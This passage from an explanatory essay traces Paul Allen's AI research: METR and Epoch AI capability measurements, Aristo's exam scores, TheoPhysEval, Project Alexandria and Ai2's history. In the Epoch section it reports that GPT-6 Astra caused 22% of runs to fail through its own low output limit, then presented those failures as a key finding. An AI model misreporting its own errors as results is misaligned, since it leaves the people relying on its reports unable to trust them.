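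Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected to this comparison. Engineers a century ago built aeroplanes because they found it easier to work out the principles of flight than to simulate a bird in detail, but a sufficiently detailed simulation of a bird's movements would still fly. He argued that the comparison therefore did not show that anyone has to understand a brain in the abstract before copying it.

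Hanson's logic was right, but so were Allen and Greaves about how much someone would have to know to copy a brain. In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Size was no longer the main obstacle. But nobody has measured the strength of all those synapses in a real mouse or how they change with experience, so the simulation is far from a copy of any particular animal's mind.

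Building intelligence from scratch has gone much better. Allen and Greaves considered the AI programs of 2011 narrow and brittle. Their explanation was that children learn about the world in general and then specialise, whereas AI researchers built narrow experts and hoped to combine them into something general. This was a good diagnosis, and it describes Halo rather well. Developers of language models now loosely follow the children's order by training a model on a huge range of text and then refining it for particular work. But Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that this would first need a science of cognition. Neural networks took their basic idea from neurons, and some early designs drew on studies of the visual cortex, but this is far less than the detailed understanding that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

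METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how much such models can do by their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found that public models were still improving fast at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

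The speed of the trend is better established than the exact horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Even so, such a fast and steady trend is hard to reconcile with the claim that capable software cannot be built without a theory of the brain.

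### Where the models fall short

METR's longest horizons come from tasks that a program can check, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Work that needs judgement is harder to train for. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at such work too. METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas those of a year earlier were clearly below it.

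The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had reported on slightly older models in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and the models generally did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A human researcher who missed a requirement in this way would have to start again,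 however good the rest of the report was. But Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, it is less surprising that models fail all the remaining ones.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to calculate that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long as the real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. He compares the company data with an extrapolation from METR's results rather than with METR's own measurements, so the exact factors deserve some caution. It is still plausible that models do much worse on ordinary work than on tidy tests, and Epoch's results also suggest this.

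### The 2045 date

This evidence doesn't settle when, or whether, a singularity will happen. The essay no longer gives a good reason to rule out 2045, because its main argument was that a singularity would first require a science of cognition, and engineers turned out not to need one for a very wide range of work. Kurzweil's forecast could still be wrong. He wrote in 2005 that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, a far higher bar than doing a researcher's job. METR's trend would have to continue for years and extend to work that nobody can easily check. Allen and Greaves also predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. At the pace of progress in 2026, that prediction looks much less safe than it did in 2011.

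## The Allen Institute for AI, from 2013 to the present

In September 2013, Allen described his two lines of research as a race and added, "I don't know which horse to bet on. I'm betting on both." GeekWire also reported that he was hopeful about AI2, which he had launched that month. He expected progress to come from "a bunch of cooperating algorithms" that could do more together than any earlier system. This fairly describes Aristo, the exam-taking program that became AI2's main successor to Halo.

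### From Halo to AI2

Oren Etzioni, whom Allen chose to run the institute, had coined the term "machine reading" for programs that extract knowledge from text. In an interview with Pasovsky (2018), *Why Stereo Systems Won’t Turn into the Death Star*, he recalled that Allen first asked him whether an AI could read a reference book and answer questions about it, and the answer was no. AURA's developers had avoided the problem by having biologists do the reading. By 2013 Halo was moving away from that approach. Xconomy's *Paul Allen Hires Oren Etzioni for New Artificial Intelligence Push* describes programs that took knowledge from science texts and crowdsourcing, with only some manual input. Etzioni thought that science produced new knowledge too quickly for people to encode it all by hand.

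He began with fewer than 10 people and planned to work from Vulcan's offices. He told GeekWire that he would consider it "a huge personal failure" if AI2 ended the way Interval Research had. *Innovators of Intelligence Look to Past* (Markoff, 2014) reports that the institute had 30 researchers and three projects by December 2014. One project was in computer vision, another was Aristo, and the third was a tool for scientists who had more papers than they could read. The tool became Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for scientific papers that opened in 2015 and is still running.

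By then Silicon Valley was turning to neural networks, but Markoff described Etzioni as a practitioner of a modern version of "good old-fashioned" AI, which is based on logic. Etzioni wanted to combine logic with machine learning. He objected to relying on learning alone because the resulting programs couldn't justify their conclusions, and he imagined a medical program telling him to give up a kidney because "that's just what the model says". Allen wrote to Markoff that he wanted a system that could "truly reason about knowledge". So AI2 started out with much the same idea of intelligence as Halo, except that the system would now have to acquire its knowledge by reading text itself.

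### How Aristo worked

Aristo took the science part of the New York Regents exams, which the state sets for pupils in the fourth, eighth and twelfth grades. It received the questions exactly as written, whereas people had to translate or simplify the questions given to Halo's programs.

One eighth-grade question asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. The right option is that they move more rapidly. To work this out, a pupil needs a fact from science, that particles move faster at higher temperatures, and a piece of everyday knowledge, that melting something involves heating it. By 2019 Aristo had eight separate programs, called solvers, that tackled such questions. Most of them scored every option independently, and Aristo combined their scores to choose an answer. Clark and colleagues divide the solvers into three groups:

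- **Search and statistics.** The simplest solver joined the question to each option in turn and searched a large collection of text for the closest sentence. This works if someone has written down that the particles in melting iron speed up, and often fails if nobody has.
- **Reasoning.** One solver used short facts that software had extracted from text, and looked for the set of facts that best connected the question to an option. Another handled only questions about how more of one thing leads to more or less of another.
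- **Language models.** Two solvers used BERT and RoBERTa, models from Google and Facebook that had learned to fill in missing words in a huge amount of text. AI2 trained them further on reading comprehension and science questions. For each option, the model received some retrieved sentences, the question and the option, and produced a score.

### From 59% to over 90%

AI2 first tested how well other people's programs could do by running a public contest on eighth-grade multiple-choice questions. It ran from October 2015 to February 2016, and 780 teams entered. Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016) report in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* that the winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31%. Guessing would get 25%, and a plain search of Wikipedia got about 41%.

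Linhart estimated that he could have reached 55% by searching text alone. His program gained the rest from clues unrelated to science, such as the length of an answer. All three prize-winners thought that reaching 80% would require deeper reasoning about what the questions meant.

Three years later Aristo scored 91.6% on the eighth-grade Regents questions and more than 83% on the twelfth-grade ones. Most of the gain came from the two solvers that used language models, which dominated Aristo's results on every set of questions. The solvers built for reasoning added little. AI2 had trained the language models cleverly for exams, but Google and Facebook had made the main advance without trying to build a system that could answer science questions.

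The "A" in the paper's title covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Aristo answered 109 of the 119 such questions in the test set correctly, or 91.6%. The contest had used different questions, so the rise from 59% isn't an exact comparison. Still, Aristo averaged 93.3% on three eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019 that didn't exist when the project began, and the improvement is too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

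### What Aristo had learned

A high score on multiple-choice questions could come from shallow tricks like Linhart's. To check, Clark and colleagues trained a version of Aristo that was given only the options, without the question. It scored 38%, better than guessing but far below the full system. They also changed words in questions to see whether the answer changed as it should. One question asks how a city can encourage people to save energy, and Aristo correctly chose cheaper bus and subway fares over cheaper petrol. When the researchers changed the options to more expensive fares and more expensive petrol, it correctly switched to petrol.

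On made-up questions containing the word "not", Aristo scored 94% without any special training. On simple counting it scored 6%, worse than guessing, because it slightly favoured the answer "three", which was rarely right. When asked how long the Moon takes to go around the Earth, it chose 365 days over 30, even though it had found several sentences giving the time as about 27.3 days. Any program with hand-written rules for arithmetic would have identified 30 as the closer number. Aristo had evidently learned some real skills from text, but the gaps in them were unlike those of a pupil.

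It couldn't explain its answers either, beyond showing the sentences it had retrieved, so it lacked the ability Allen and Etzioni had most wanted. Clark and colleagues wrote that a true Digital Aristotle should also write long answers, design experiments and discuss its reasoning with a user. They considered this largely out of reach in 2019, but thought it might come sooner than people expected.

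### From school science to theoretical physics

School exams are now far too easy to test the best models, and *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used research calculations instead. The team asked physicists for 50 problems with unpublished answers. Many were variations on recent papers. One is to redo a calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime for four dimensions. A solver has to find or recall the original method, adapt the equations, and write a program to solve them numerically. Solving the problem took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

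OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of less than $3. The physicists had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. Weaker models made cruder errors. On the black hole problem, two of them used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 without web search. Some of these problems depend on formulas and notation from specialist papers, so the model must have learned much of the literature in training. Halo's teams had to encode chemistry by hand, whereas a language model can now acquire much of physics without that work.

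Unlike Halo's examiners, Chandra and colleagues checked only the final answers, not the explanations. They also ran each model just once, and some of the physicists had used AI tools on their own problems, so the answers may not have been completely secret. The problems were calculations in which known methods lead to a definite result. In the physicists' experience, current models are much worse at choosing an interesting question, or at replacing a problem that is too hard with a similar but manageable one, though they have no measurements to support this.

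### Project Alexandria and common sense

In February 2018, before language models had transformed Aristo, Allen committed $125 million to AI2 over three years. The money was for the institute's existing work and for Project Alexandria, a new effort to give computers common sense. GeekWire, citing the New York Times, said the commitment would double AI2's budget.

"AI still lacks what most 10-year-olds possess: ordinary common sense," Allen said in the announcement on PR Newswire (2018). He thought early AI researchers had been right to work on common sense but had stalled, and that AI could not approach human abilities in research, medicine or business without it. Etzioni gave the example of asking whether socks put in a drawer will still be there tomorrow. No system then in use could reliably answer a broad range of such questions.

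A standard test of this ability uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." People can tell that "it" means the trophy, and that changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, because it is the same in both versions. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) reports that the best program in a 2016 contest of this type, the Winograd Schema Challenge, scored 58%, short of the 90% required for the prize.

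AI2 planned to combine what its programs had learned from text and images with knowledge collected from the public, in one large store that other AI systems could use. Yejin Choi, a language researcher at the University of Washington who led the project, told GeekWire that it would also create standard tests of common sense. Her team produced both the store and the tests. ATOMIC, published in 2019, contains about 877,000 everyday inferences written by crowdworkers, for example that someone who receives a compliment will probably return it. The team then trained a language model, COMET, to write new inferences, and human judges accepted roughly three-quarters of them. This was a clever way around the problem that had hampered Cyc, because people had to supply only examples and the model could fill in the rest.

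The tests have probably mattered more than the store of knowledge. HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday event. When the team released it in 2019, people scored over 95% and the best model less than 50%. WinoGrande contains about 44,000 problems like the one about the trophy. People scored 94% on it and the best model 79%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag and 87.5% on WinoGrande. Developers now rarely report either score for their newest models because there is little room left for improvement.

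Allen was right in 2018 that the lack of common sense held AI back. But GPT-4 learned most of what the tests measure from ordinary text, without a special library of common sense. Some of its success may reflect memorization, because the questions had been online for years and could have been in the training data. The questions are also short written puzzles, and a multiple-choice test is less suited to measuring how well a system copes with unanticipated situations, an ability mentioned in Allen's announcement.

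### Etzioni, Allen and the dangers of AI

Etzioni also argued that Alexandria would make AI safer for people. Boyle (2018), in *Will common-sense AI keep us safer?*, illustrates the project by asking whether an elephant or a basketball would fit through a doorway. The idea is presumably that a machine without such knowledge may follow an instruction literally and do unintended harm.

Etzioni worried far more about incompetent machines than hostile ones. He told Pasovsky that fearing AI was like fearing that a stereo with automatic controls would turn into the Death Star. In his experience, he said, programs make every mistake they can. But he wanted regulators to oversee particular uses of AI, such as in cars and weapons.

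It would be a mistake to attribute all this to Allen. His own statement about Alexandria doesn't mention safety, and he seems to have left no public statement about dangers from AI. The closest thing is Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, which says, in the magazine's words rather than his, that he formed AI2 to focus on the technology's potential benefits and to counter some of the messages about it. He may have thought the question premature. In 2014 he told Markoff that "full A.I.", in the sense of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was "probably a hundred years away (or more)". He mentioned HAL, which murders most of its crew, only as a measure of ability.

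Etzioni was nearly as sceptical. In 2018 he predicted that AI systems would still be narrow in ten years, able to win at Go but not to notice that the room was on fire. With two years left, his prediction looks badly wrong, since a single language model can now write software, discuss a photograph and do research physics.

### AI2 after Allen

Allen died in October 2018. Etzioni left in 2022, and Ali Farhadi took over in July 2023. Farhadi, a computer vision researcher, had co-founded Xnor.ai, one of AI2's most successful spin-offs, which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million.

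The institute, which now writes its name Ai2, became best known for OLMo, a series of language models it began releasing in 2024. Ai2 publishes the training data and methods along with the finished models, while many companies that let people download their models keep the data and methods private. An outside researcher who gets a strange answer from OLMo can search the training data for the cause, which nobody but its developer can do with a model like GPT-6 Astra. The US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia are backing a five-year, $152 million project at Ai2 to build open models for science.

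That is a lot of money for a non-profit but very little compared with what the leading companies spend. Farhadi left in March 2026. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale, which Hilf doubted was the best use of charitable money. Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi for its superintelligence team, along with Ranjay Krishna, who had led Ai2's models for images and text, and Hanna Hajishirzi, one of the leaders of both OLMo and the $152 million project.

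Ai2's funding was changing too. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions and launched in August 2025. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund would stop giving Ai2 general annual funding and consider individual proposals instead, and that it would probably favor practical applications over building general-purpose models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still working out its strategy. The fund is also paying for some open models in biology, according to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*.

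Peter Clark became interim chief executive, as he had after Etzioni left. His career covers nearly the whole history of Allen's AI research, including its shift from hand-written knowledge to learning from data. He worked on Halo's chemistry pilot while at Boeing, helped build AURA, and then joined AI2 at its start and led Aristo.

Ai2 has continued to release models under its new funding, though small ones. On 30 November 2026 it began a week of four releases with Olmicro, a set of five language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 saved copies of each model throughout training, so researchers can see when an ability first appears and whether it appears earlier in larger models. A day later, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a small research agent trained entirely in simulated environments to search for information. Ai2's applied work is also growing. Google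 is giving it about $5 million to turn a weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate up to 50 years ahead (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

The CellOLMo project now brings together work from Allen's two institutes. According to Ai2's job advertisement *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, it will combine an open language model with the Allen Institute's measurements of gene activity in single brain cells, starting with an atlas of Alzheimer's disease. Other groups have already trained models on such measurements alone. The CellOLMo team wants to know whether a model also trained on biology text does better, for instance at recognising cell types in brains from new donors. It plans to compare this model with models trained without the text, so a negative result would also be informative.
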